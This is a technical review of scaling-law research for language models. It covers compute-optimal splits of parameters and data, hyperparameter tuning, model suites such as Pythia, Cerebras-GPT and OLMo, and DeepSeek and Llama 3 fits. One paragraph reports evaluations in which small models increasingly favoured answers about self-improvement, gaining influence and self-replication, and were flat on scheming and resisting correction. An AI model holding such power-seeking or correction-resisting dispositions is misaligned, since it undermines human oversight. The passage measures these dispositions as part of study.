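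The results depended heavily on the learning rate. When Li and colleagues kept only the runs at the learning rate best for their largest models, the formula fitted the data most closely. When they kept only the runs at the rate best for their smallest models, the fit was looser but the result was nearest to Chinchilla's. A researcher who chose a fit by its agreement with Chinchilla would therefore have chosen the wrong one. Some researchers also assume that the two exponents in the loss formula, α and β, are equal. This makes the fit more stable, and it brought the result close to Chinchilla's in all three datasets that Li and colleagues tried. But it also fixes the exponent for model size at exactly 0.5, regardless of the data. Kaplan's formula was harder to work with, because however they fitted it, it gave a single token as the optimal amount of training data.

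Li and colleagues tried five ways of starting the search for the formula's constants. On the losses from Porian's experiment, four of them gave nearly the same answer, with a ratio similar to Chinchilla's. The answers varied more on the runs Li's team did themselves. Li's team suspects that trying a few widely spaced learning rates adds noise, because some models happen to be trained nearer their best rate than others. They recommend fixing the rate or, as Porian's team did, setting it by a formula.

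*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) tested another assumption, that only a model's size matters, not its shape. Most scaling studies use models with similar proportions. This group, from the University of Maryland and Columbia University, trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each on 350 billion tokens, and released more than 4,000 saved versions. A US government supercomputing award paid for the computer time, giving the group a much larger academic budget than Porian's.

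They estimated the exponent with two of DeepMind's methods, one using the lowest-loss models and the other using the loss formula, and repeated both on different parts of the data.

| Runs used | Exponent from the lowest-loss models | Exponent from the loss formula |
|---|---|---|
| All main runs | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.80 | 0.75 |
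| Separate runs at half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Separate runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

On the same main runs, one method nearly gives Chinchilla's exponent and the other nearly gives Kaplan's, even though both count every parameter. The 0.80 is easy to discount because, after 120 billion tokens, even a 2-billion-parameter model has trained on 60 tokens per parameter, so that row contains no runs near Chinchilla's ratio. The 0.70 is harder to discount, though batch size may explain part of it. McLeish and colleagues used about 4 million tokens per step for every model, so a 50-million-parameter model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after only about 250 steps. Porian and colleagues found the same problem in Kaplan's small runs. McLeish and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so this explanation remains a guess.

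They also picked five of their models that resembled five of DeepMind's and fitted the formula to each set. DeepMind's exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61, and their own fell from 0.70 to 0.63. Some guides to scaling laws consider five models sufficient.

The models' shape had a consistent effect. Deep, narrow models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, while wide, shallow ones reached a given loss in fewer hours on the group's hardware. The best shape depends on whether a developer is limited by operations or by time, and wide, shallow models may not save time for developers who divide the work among their chips differently.

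### Laws from very small models

Li and colleagues found that keeping only models of up to about 100 million parameters sharply changed the predicted best ratio. Lourie and colleagues, most of them at Meta, attributed such problems to poor tuning, so leaving small models out may not be necessary.

They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for validation, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. At each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters. They found that 4 or 16 combinations were too few, 64 gave a visible law that predicted larger models poorly, and 256 gave an accurate one.

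Small models need more attempts because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of random combinations of settings brought the 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28 percent for the 134-million-parameter model. With four attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92^4, or 28 percent, for the small model and 73 percent for the larger one, so the small model will usually look worse than it is. Fitting a precise scaling law takes many more attempts than this calculation suggests, because 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard, equal to almost 0.3 in loss per token if a token averages four characters.

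The extra attempts take little compute. Compute grows with the square of model size if data grows in proportion, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 combinations on the smallest model takes less than half a percent of the compute for that one run.

Some of their other findings seem to conflict with the earlier studies, but Lourie and colleagues were predicting loss, while the earlier studies were estimating the best split. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time, but a way of counting can give a smooth curve for loss and still distort the exponent for model size. They also found that lowering the learning rate during training reduced the squared error on the test model by 98 percent, whereas Porian and colleagues had found that it hardly mattered. Lowering the rate can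 improve every run substantially while leaving the best split almost unchanged, which is what Porian and colleagues saw.

The test model had eight times as many parameters as the largest in the fit, or about 60 times the compute if data grew in proportion. Lourie and colleagues are much less optimistic about extrapolating further. They fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs from the same four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. Small models' losses are so far above the irreducible loss that they provide little information about its value. A developer therefore can't choose between two designs by extending both curves a long way and picking the lower one.

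Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on an old question, where to place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The original Transformer of 2017 applied them after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm). Later designs apply them to each block's input (pre-norm), a choice the field took about three years to settle on. For pre-norm, they ran 128 random combinations of settings at each of three sizes, 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For post-norm, they ran 511, 512 and 128 combinations at the same sizes. They fitted their prediction to the two smaller sizes and checked it against the largest. Pre-norm was easier to tune and had the better scaling curve over the range they tested.

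Beyond the range of the data, the prediction depended on whether both designs approach the same irreducible loss. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-norm does better. The group chose pre-norm because it was ahead where they had data and post-norm was hard to tune at every size. That choice is sensible and agrees with current practice, but they knew the accepted answer before they started. The case for the method would be stronger if it had settled a question that was still open.

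I don't think this work refutes the warning about models under 100 million parameters. Li and colleagues extrapolated the best ratio to budgets far beyond their data, a kind of extrapolation that Lourie and colleagues also advise against. Li's team searched carefully for good learning rates but took most other settings from earlier papers, so poor tuning could explain some of the shift they saw. Nobody seems to have repeated their test with fully tuned small models.

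### When a small replication fails

If an academic group trains a dozen small models and can't reproduce a developer's scaling law, the law may be wrong or the small models may be undertrained. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5 per token at their lowest compute budgets, but made little difference at their highest. An overly long warmup and poorly tuned settings therefore make the curve too steep, because they raise the loss of small models more than that of larger ones. A group that tried only a few settings would have little reason to conclude that the developer's law is wrong.

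A successful replication can mislead in the same way. When Porian and colleagues copied Kaplan's set-up, they reproduced his exponent on two datasets, and a group that stopped there would have reported that it had confirmed his result. That group would not have noticed a problem in the curve of loss against compute either. The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while ignoring the output layer made their compute look too low. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the faulty curve lay almost on top of the corrected one.

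Poor tuning can also serve as an excuse, since a defender of any scaling law can answer a conflicting result by asking for more tuning. Researchers who know the expected answer may also stop correcting their set-up once they reach it. It therefore helps to test tuning in a way that doesn't depend on the answer. Lourie and colleagues check whether the best results of a random search follow the statistical pattern expected near an optimum. If they don't, the search has probably not gone far enough. Porian and colleagues noticed that only their fully tuned runs gave a loss curve that extrapolated well. They then trained one more model with about three times the compute of their largest budget, and its loss fell on the predicted trend.

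Porian and colleagues also note that each problem they found should fade with scale. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and exact settings matter less. Academic budgets are therefore enough to find errors in the small runs that developers extrapolate from.

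## Model suites released for study: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo

Few academics can afford to repeat such experiments with models above a billion parameters. At that size they mostly rely on suites, which are families of models that someone else has trained at several sizes and released. A suite's builders choose its model sizes and token counts, which limits the scaling questions that other researchers can answer with it.

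### Pythia and Cerebras-GPT

EleutherAI built Pythia for research on how language models change during training and with size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all eight models in each set received the same text in the same order. EleutherAI released the weights, data, code and 154 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each model, with a tool that reconstructs the exact text used at each training step. The largest run took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4 percent of Chinchilla's training compute.

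The group preferred consistency to performance, so it used batches of about 2 million tokens for every model. This was four to eight times the usual size for the small models, but the group saw no harm from it in the finished models. However, a 70-million-parameter model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after fewer than 700 steps at that batch size, so its checkpoint from that point probably has the same weakness as Kaplan's small runs.

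Cerebras Systems, a chip company, followed the Chinchilla recipe instead. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on the Pile with about 20 tokens per parameter. The token counts rise from 2.2 billion to 257 billion, and the compute from 2.6 × 10^18 to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Cerebras released the final weights and the code. It trained the models on its own hardware, which the paper also promotes, so it had a commercial reason to report smooth scaling but no obvious reason to favour DeepMind's ratio of tokens to parameters. Joel Hestness, who led the project, had also led the 2017 Baidu study.

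Dey and colleagues measured the loss of both suites on the same held-out part of the Pile and corrected for Pythia's different tokenizer. Each pair of models below used nearly the same compute.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 300 billion | about 730 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.971 |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 53 billion | 20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.834 |
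| Pythia 2.8B | 300 billion | about 107 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 1.720 |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 133 billion | 20 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.704 |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.582 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 257 billion | 20 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.572 |

The Pythia model's loss is 0.137 higher in the first pair but only 0.010 higher in the last, where the two ratios are close. This supports the Chinchilla paper's claim that training a small model on a very large amount of text uses training compute inefficiently. However, the suites also differ in architecture, which may account for some of the difference in loss, and the comparison doesn't test ratios below 20.

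Training on extra tokens can still be worthwhile if a model will be used heavily. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model has a much lower loss than the Cerebras model of almost the same size (1.720 against 1.834) and takes about the same compute to run. Dey and colleagues added the compute used to serve users to the compute used in training, and estimated that most Cerebras-GPT models lose their advantage over Pythia once each has processed around 200 billion tokens in use.

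### Testing Chinchilla's ratio and hyperparameter transfer

Dey and colleagues fitted the loss of their models to a power law in training compute C:

L(C) = (C / 5.984 × 10^22)^−0.0737 + 0.5066

To test extrapolation, Cerebras fitted a similar law to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and used it to predict the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model. The actual loss was within 0.5 percent of the prediction, an error of at most 0.008. Under the fitted law, a change of about 10 percent in compute would change the loss by that much. The error is also small compared with the 0.13 drop in loss between the two largest models. But the prediction extrapolated compute by a factor of less than 4, compared with roughly 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss, and Cerebras published the prediction together with the result.

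The constant 0.5066 is less reliable than the curve. It is far below the suite's lowest loss, 1.572, so the data provide little evidence of where the curve levels off. It also can't be compared with the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for DeepMind's text, since the 13-billion-parameter model's loss on the Pile is already lower than that.

Every main run used Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so the fitted law cannot test that ratio. Dey and colleagues tested it separately by training models of 111, 256 and 590 million parameters on different amounts of data. The best results came at 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which they estimated at about 0.35 percent of the loss. The differences were small because, according to a curve they fitted to DeepMind's published charts, going from 20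 to 40 tokens per parameter raises the loss by only about 0.3 percent.

Dey and colleagues concluded that 20 tokens per parameter is nearly optimal on the Pile. I think their evidence shows that 20 is close enough to the optimum to add little loss, but not that it is better than 30. They also did not test the ratio themselves on models above 590 million parameters. For larger models they relied on Pythia, whose 12-billion-parameter model, trained at 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss 0.3 percent higher than their scaling law predicts.

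Cerebras also tested hyperparameter transfer using the rescaling rules from *Tensor Programs V*, known as µP. It tried 200 random combinations of settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used the best settings for five larger models, the biggest of which had 2.7 billion parameters, almost 70 times as many. The search took about 3 percent as much compute as training the biggest model.

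The five µP models' losses averaged 0.43 percent below the law fitted to the standard suite and followed a smoother trend, with a scatter of 0.04 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for the standard models. This is good evidence for the transfer claim, and it comes from a company that had no part in making the claim. The smoothness may be partly luck, since five runs would normally scatter by more than 0.04 percent if repeated runs vary by 0.35 percent. The standard models also had lower losses at two of the five sizes, 256 million and 2.7 billion parameters, though Dey and colleagues thought they had been lucky with their settings for the larger one. Cerebras did not try µP on its two largest models.

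### Why a fixed ratio hides the separate effects of size and data

Researchers can't use either suite's finished models to determine how much of the loss comes from limited size and how much from limited data. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same number of tokens, so the data term B/D^β in the loss formula is a constant, and a fit can't separate it from the irreducible loss. With Besiroglu's refitted constants, the data term at 300 billion tokens is 0.13, so someone who fitted loss against model size alone would estimate the irreducible loss at 1.95 instead of 1.82. Pythia's checkpoints vary in the number of tokens, but EleutherAI set the learning-rate schedule for the full run, so a checkpoint at 50 billion tokens is not equivalent to the final model from a run planned for 50 billion tokens.

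Cerebras-GPT varies both quantities, but always together. If D = kN, where k is the number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

and if the two exponents are equal, it reduces to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A or B separately. Suppose both exponents are 0.35, and one law has A = 480 and B = 1,600 while another has A = 760 and B = 800. At 20 tokens per parameter, the sum is about 1,040 for both, so they predict almost the same loss at every model size. But for a model with a billion parameters trained on 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by 0.11. The best ratio is also 31 tokens per parameter under the first law and just over 1 under the second.

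Real exponents usually differ a little, so the runs contain some information about A and B, but only a little. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the condition number for A and B, a standard measure of how unevenly the data determine the constants, grows as 1/(α − β)^2. DeepMind's published exponents differ by 0.06 and Besiroglu's by 0.018, so the condition number is about 11 times as large on Besiroglu's figures.

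Dey and colleagues avoided this error by fitting loss only to compute, for which runs at a single ratio are enough. Anyone who uses their seven models to fit the full formula, or to predict the loss at a different ratio, could still make it. Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published studies that had fitted a law with both terms, and found that 13 had too little spread in their ratios. DeepMind's original runs have more than enough. Two sets of runs from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind OLMo, have too little: the small models used for OLMo's benchmark forecasts, which have four ratios from 20 to 200, and DataDecide, which has one. Most of the 13 fell only slightly short, and Kricheli and colleagues say that such fits are still usable, although they determine the split between size and data only weakly.

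Their experiments support the algebra less firmly than the headline figure of 97.3 percent suggests. They trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters, some at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 and some on a grid that varied size and data separately. Laws fitted to the grid predicted other runs better than laws fitted to the fixed-ratio runs in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. But these comparisons reuse the same training runs with different formulas and random starts for the fit, so they amount to far fewer than 1,500 independent tests. In a smaller experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, the grid gave better predictions in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized samples from ten public collections of training runs, grids gave better predictions only half the time at their main threshold.

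The algebra is sound, but nobody has yet measured how much a fixed ratio harms predictions for large models. The remedy takes little extra compute in any case. Kricheli and colleagues suggest dividing the runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400.

### Memorisation and random variation in Pythia

Pythia's public data and checkpoints let researchers study behaviour that average loss doesn't show, such as memorisation, which can expose private information. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then checked where memorised passages appeared in the training data, which requires knowing the training order. The passages were spread evenly, although several of the researchers had expected models to memorise more of the text they had seen late in training. A developer therefore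 can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied whether trial runs that use less compute could predict which passages a large model will memorise. This is harder than predicting loss because the forecast has to be right about individual passages, whereas errors on single passages can cancel out in an average. They fitted scaling laws to the forecasts' recall, which is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the trial run had identified. They aimed for high recall because a missed passage may contain personal data, and they used the laws to recommend which trial run to choose for a given amount of compute.

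Later work suggests that passages a model will memorise can be distinguished from others much earlier in training than first reported. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia's predictions token by token and found that much of the memorising happens in the first 20,000 of 143,000 steps. The strict 32-token test detects it late because a model that gets 31 tokens right still fails.

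Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues also compared the Pythia models' accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions with how often the relevant numbers and names appeared in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy and frequency became correlated after about 65,000 steps, 45 percent of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models and earlier checkpoints, so a researcher who had studied only those would not have predicted it.

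Pythia originally had only one run for each size and dataset, which made it hard to distinguish a trend from chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes, and varied the random starting point and the order of the text. It found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. Pythia's main trends are therefore less likely to be due to chance, but the exceptions matter when fitting a curve to single runs, because one unusual model at the end of a short series can noticeably change the slope.

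### How gaps between kinds of text change with scale

A falling average loss can also hide uneven progress. To measure this, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained and released 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. The work came out of Marin, an open research project that also publishes forecasts of its own training runs. The group trained 85 models on each of three public datasets, using IsoFLOP budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The suite therefore varies model size and data separately, unlike the finished models in Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, but its largest budget is about one six-thousandth of Chinchilla's.

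For two kinds of text, Held and colleagues took the ratio of the losses and fitted a power law to it:

G(C) = γC^Δ

Here γ sets the size of the gap and Δ sets how it changes with compute. If the harder text's loss is the numerator, a negative Δ means the gap narrows and a positive Δ means it widens.

On MMLU, the gaps between academic fields shrank. For models trained on one of the datasets, Nemotron-CC, loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the range, while loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The law can't be extended far because it has no term for irreducible loss. On the same trend, another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the humanities loss about 17 percent below the science loss, which seems unlikely.

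Scale affected regional varieties of English differently. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English but widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lankan English. Gaps tended to close faster for countries with more English speakers online, probably because more of their writing is in the training data. When Held and colleagues increased only the number of tokens for a 40-million-parameter model, the gaps hardly changed. When they increased only the model size, the gaps changed much as they had when compute increased. A suite with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters could not have separated the two effects.

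They also used a set of risk evaluations from Anthropic, which measure how much probability a model gives to answers that express a risky attitude. As compute grew, the models gave more probability to answers about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. The probability of answers about scheming or resisting correction stayed level or fell. I would read little into this for frontier models. The probabilities stayed close to 50 percent, and the fastest fall was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The models were also small and had no post-training, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Agreeing with a statement about scheming is also very different from carrying out a scheme.

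### OLMo's full training record

Ai2's OLMo models come from much larger training runs, and Ai2 has published more about how it trained them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and says they are competitive with open-weight models of similar size such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Ai2 released the datasets, the training and evaluation code, the checkpoints and the logs. If the largest model was trained on all 6 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice Chinchilla's compute.

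The record lets outsiders investigate why a run turned out as it did. They can find the step at which the loss jumped and look up the text the model was training on, or resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed. They can also search the training data for benchmark questions. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists studies of how models acquire and forget knowledge among the uses of Ai2's models. This evidence complements a scaling curve because it can expose a fault in a single large run that the final loss would not explain.

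The main OLMo releases make a poor scaling curve by themselves, because each generation has only two or three large sizes, too few to fit a law with several constants. Combining generations doesn't help, because the recipe changes between them. For OLMo 2, Ai2 altered the architecture to make training more stable and added new data for the late stages. If a newer model has a lower loss than its predecessor, outsiders have to separate out the effect of these changes before they can attribute the improvement to compute.

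*Olmo 3* (2025) presents models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released what it calls the model flow, which covers every stage from the first training data to the finished assistants. According to Particle News' *Allen Institute for AI Releases Olmo 3 with Full Model Flow Transparency*, the main training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. That would give the larger model about 180 tokens per parameter and a training budget close to OLMo 2's. In Ai2's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is the strongest fully open one and comes close to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 model of the same size, with a sixth of the training tokens. In March 2026, Ai2 changed the architecture again with Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces part of the Transformer design with recurrent layers.

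In June 2026, people outside Ai2 suggested that it would soon stop training OLMo models from scratch. Ai2 was certainly changing. Its May newsletter carried an interview with its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, about Ai2's future. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on OLMo's post-training, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that changes had clearly been coming since Olmo 3, and that he never got another big post-training project going. His remark doesn't show that Ai2 has stopped training new models from scratch.

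Ai2's statements do not confirm the suggestion. When it announced a new publicly funded computing cluster, Ai2 said that it was merging its language work with its work on images and other data, and investing in agents, which are models that plan and use tools. In October 2026, it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ai2 would have less reason to build this software if it had given up large training runs, though it could have built it for others to use. If the next OLMo is a mixture-of-experts model, outsiders will get a detailed record of a design closer to current frontier practice, but they will find it even harder to place on the same curve as earlier versions.

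## Scaling analyses published by DeepSeek and Meta

The largest OLMo run took about 10^24 FLOP, and academic experiments stop far below that. Evidence from larger runs has to come from companies that train big models and publicly describe how they planned them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its scaling experiments in January 2024 in *DeepSeek LLM* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that July, which covers a training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 64 times Chinchilla's compute.

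DeepSeek and Meta compete with the closed laboratories, so they had no reason to protect OpenAI's or DeepMind's results. They also committed large budgets based on their own scaling laws, which gave them a good reason to get those laws right. But as developers themselves, they chose what to report and would have had little reason to publish a failed forecast. Neither released its training text, and outsiders who wanted Meta's measurements had to read them off a chart, as Epoch AI had done with DeepMind's. Their papers are therefore only partial checks on the closed laboratories' claims.

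### DeepSeek's laws for size, data and training settings

According to the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), DeepSeek ran its experiments at eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and tried ten splits between model size and data at each. It measured model size as M, the number of operations per training token, excluding the vocabulary layers. Differences in counting parameters had caused much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. With M, training compute is C = MD, where D is the number of training tokens, so the approximation of six operations per parameter isn't needed. M can also include the operations used to compare tokens with one another, which add no parameters.

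DeepSeek's fitted laws for the best split were

M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757

The exponents add up to 1 and the coefficients multiply to 1, as they must if MD = C. DeepSeek also fitted laws for two training settings:

batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271 and learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the best batch size and lowers the best learning rate by a quarter.

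DeepSeek applied its laws to two models, with 7 and 67 billion parameters, but published its predictions with the finished models rather than registering them beforehand. The table below shows the formulas' recommended values at the two ends of the experimental range and for compute-optimal models of those two sizes, with the number of parameters approximated as M/6.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate |
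|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest experiment | 10^17 | 23 million | 0.7 billion | 30 | 0.1 million | 0.0023 |
| Largest experiment | 3 × 10^20 | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 21 | 1.5 million | 0.0009 |
| 7-billion model | 5.3 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 126 billion | 18 | 3.7 million | 0.0006 |
| 67-billion model | 3.9 × 10^23 | 67 billion | 975 billion | 15 | 15 million | 0.00035 |

Applying the scaling laws to DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model requires extrapolating compute by a factor of about 1,300. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters changes slowly with compute, and near the top of the experimental range it is almost exactly the same as Chinchilla's.

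Porian and colleagues, an academic group working with much smaller budgets, independently tested DeepSeek's laws for training settings. They modelled their tuning on DeepSeek's and found laws that roughly agreed, although they fitted theirs to model size instead of compute. They disagreed with the usual value of 0.95 for β2, which controls how far back the optimiser averages the size of past updates. That value did poorly with small batches, and clear trends appeared only after they also tried higher values.

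### Whether better data calls for larger models

DeepSeek repeated its experiment on three datasets: an early version of its in-house text, a later version, and OpenWebText2, the public dataset that Porian's group also used. The exponents for model size were 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578, respectively. If compute grows a thousandfold, the optimal model size grows 22-fold on the first dataset, 37-fold on the second and 54-fold on the third. DeepSeek's researchers attributed the increase to data quality. They argued that high-quality text is logically clearer and easier to predict once a model has trained on enough of it, so extra compute is better used to add parameters.

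This explanation holds only if OpenWebText2 is the cleanest of the three datasets and the early in-house text is the least clean. Outsiders can't check how the two in-house versions rank because DeepSeek released neither. OpenWebText2 also differs in source and size. It comes from Reddit and contains only about 30 billion tokens, fewer than the optimum under DeepSeek's formula for its largest budget. If DeepSeek used the same budgets for all three datasets, some of the largest runs on OpenWebText2 must have repeated text. Repetition makes extra tokens less useful, which would favour larger models for a reason unrelated to quality.

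Porian's group provides a cleaner comparison because it trained on OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb with the same code and settings. Its final exponents were 0.52 for OpenWebText2 and 0.50 for RefinedWeb, and their 95 percent intervals overlap. DeepSeek's exponent on OpenWebText2 is 0.06 higher than Porian's, about the same as the difference DeepSeek found between OpenWebText2 and its later in-house text. DeepSeek left the vocabulary layers out of its counts, which may explain part of the difference from Porian's result.

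Llama 3 doesn't fit DeepSeek's data-quality explanation well either. Meta filtered its text heavily, and about a quarter of the training mix was mathematics and reasoning and 17 percent was code. If clean, logical text favoured larger models, Llama 3's exponent for model size should be high, but it is about 0.46, close to the figure for DeepSeek's early data. The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways for this to refute DeepSeek, but it makes the explanation less convincing as a general rule.

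Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, proposed that scaling laws depend on how predictable the text is, measured by how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. He generated artificial languages from grammars of increasing complexity, trained models of 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on them, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each language. His constants imply a model-size exponent of 0.55 for the most compressible language and 0.20 for the least compressible, for which most of any extra compute should therefore go to data. He also found that computer code compresses better than ordinary prose, which agrees with the slightly higher exponent that Hoffmann's group found for code.

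The direction of the effect is plausible, but its estimated size is unreliable. Four of Pandey's five fitted laws have a negative irreducible loss, in one case −1,693, although prediction error can't fall below zero. He used at most 100 million training tokens, so his largest model was trained on only one token for every 14 parameters, and he started every model at the same learning rate. Compressibility also isn't the same as quality, since removing garbled text makes a dataset easier to compress but removing repeated boilerplate makes it harder.

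The data probably does affect the best split, as DeepSeek claimed, but the evidence doesn't show that quality is the cause. The effect is also much smaller in Porian's controlled comparison than in DeepSeek's results. Published results for ordinary Transformers on web text vary almost as widely as those for DeepSeek's three datasets. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, by Czech, Xu and colleagues, lists such results, including exponents of 0.458 from an OLMo study and 0.575 from a study that compared Transformers with a rival design.

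### Llama 3's split

Meta ran IsoFLOP experiments at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each budget it fitted a parabola to the losses and took the lowest point as the best split. It then fitted a power law to the best number of tokens:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta extrapolated this law to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times its largest experimental budget, and calculated that the optimal model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

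Putting the printed constants into the law gives 10.5 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion. The difference comes from rounding, as it did with part of the Chinchilla formula. Czech and colleagues cite the exponent in Meta's paper as 0.537, which gives about 16 trillion. The law is extrapolated so far beyond the data that the exponent's third decimal place changes the result by more than 5 trillion tokens.

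Meta's setup avoids the overly long warmup and fixed batch size that Porian's group criticized in Kaplan's. Every run had a warmup of 2,000 steps. If the smallest budget used the smallest batches, of 250,000 tokens, the warmup lasted about 0.5 billion tokens, while the best run at that budget trained on about 3.5 billion. Meta also raised the batch size with compute, from 250,000 tokens to 4 million.

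The next table compares the three analyses at Llama 3's compute budget. The Chinchilla row is based on 20 tokens per parameter, and the DeepSeek row on the scaling law DeepSeek fitted to its later in-house text.

| Analysis | Model-size exponent | Token exponent | Largest budget in the fit (FLOP) | Best model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
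| Chinchilla (IsoFLOP) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3 × 10^21 | 560 billion | 11.3 trillion | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.524 | 0.476 | 3 × 10^20 | 740 billion | 8.6 trillion | 12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.463 | 0.537 | 10^22 | 402 billion | 16.55 trillion | 41 |

The recommended sizes differ by almost a factor of two, but the losses hardly differ. According to the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the loss of the model Meta trained is less than 0.001 above the lowest possible for its compute, which is equivalent to wasting about 6 percent of that compute. DeepSeek's split between model size and data would waste about 1 percent. These figures are rough because they assume that a formula fitted to DeepMind's text also holds for other text and at 65 times Chinchilla's compute.

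Meta's IsoFLOP curves also became flatter around the minimum as compute increased, and Meta concluded that small changes in the split between model size and training tokens would make little difference to the flagship model's performance. The smaller model is cheaper to serve, because a 405-billion-parameter model uses a little over half as much compute per token as a 740-billion-parameter one.

The three analyses agree well enough for a company choosing a model size, but less well for forecasting how much text developers will need. As compute grows, the exponents in DeepSeek's law imply that the best number of tokens per parameter falls slowly, while those in Meta's imply that it rises. The two laws would therefore give very different forecasts for ten years from now.

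### Errors from fitting parabolas

Meta and DeepSeek both found their best splits by fitting parabolas to IsoFLOP curves. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, written by researchers at the Open Athena AI Foundation and the University of Michigan, shows that this method gives slightly wrong answers even when the measurements contain no noise. The cause is the shape of the curve. With compute fixed, D equals C/6N, and the Chinchilla formula becomes

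L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As the model grows, the second term falls and the third rises. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetrical around its lowest point when plotted against the logarithm of N, and a fitted parabola has its lowest point in exactly the same place. If α is larger, the loss rises more steeply when the model is too small than when it is too large. Because a parabola is symmetrical, the best-fitting one then has its lowest point too far towards the gentler side, so the estimated optimum has too large a model and too few tokens.

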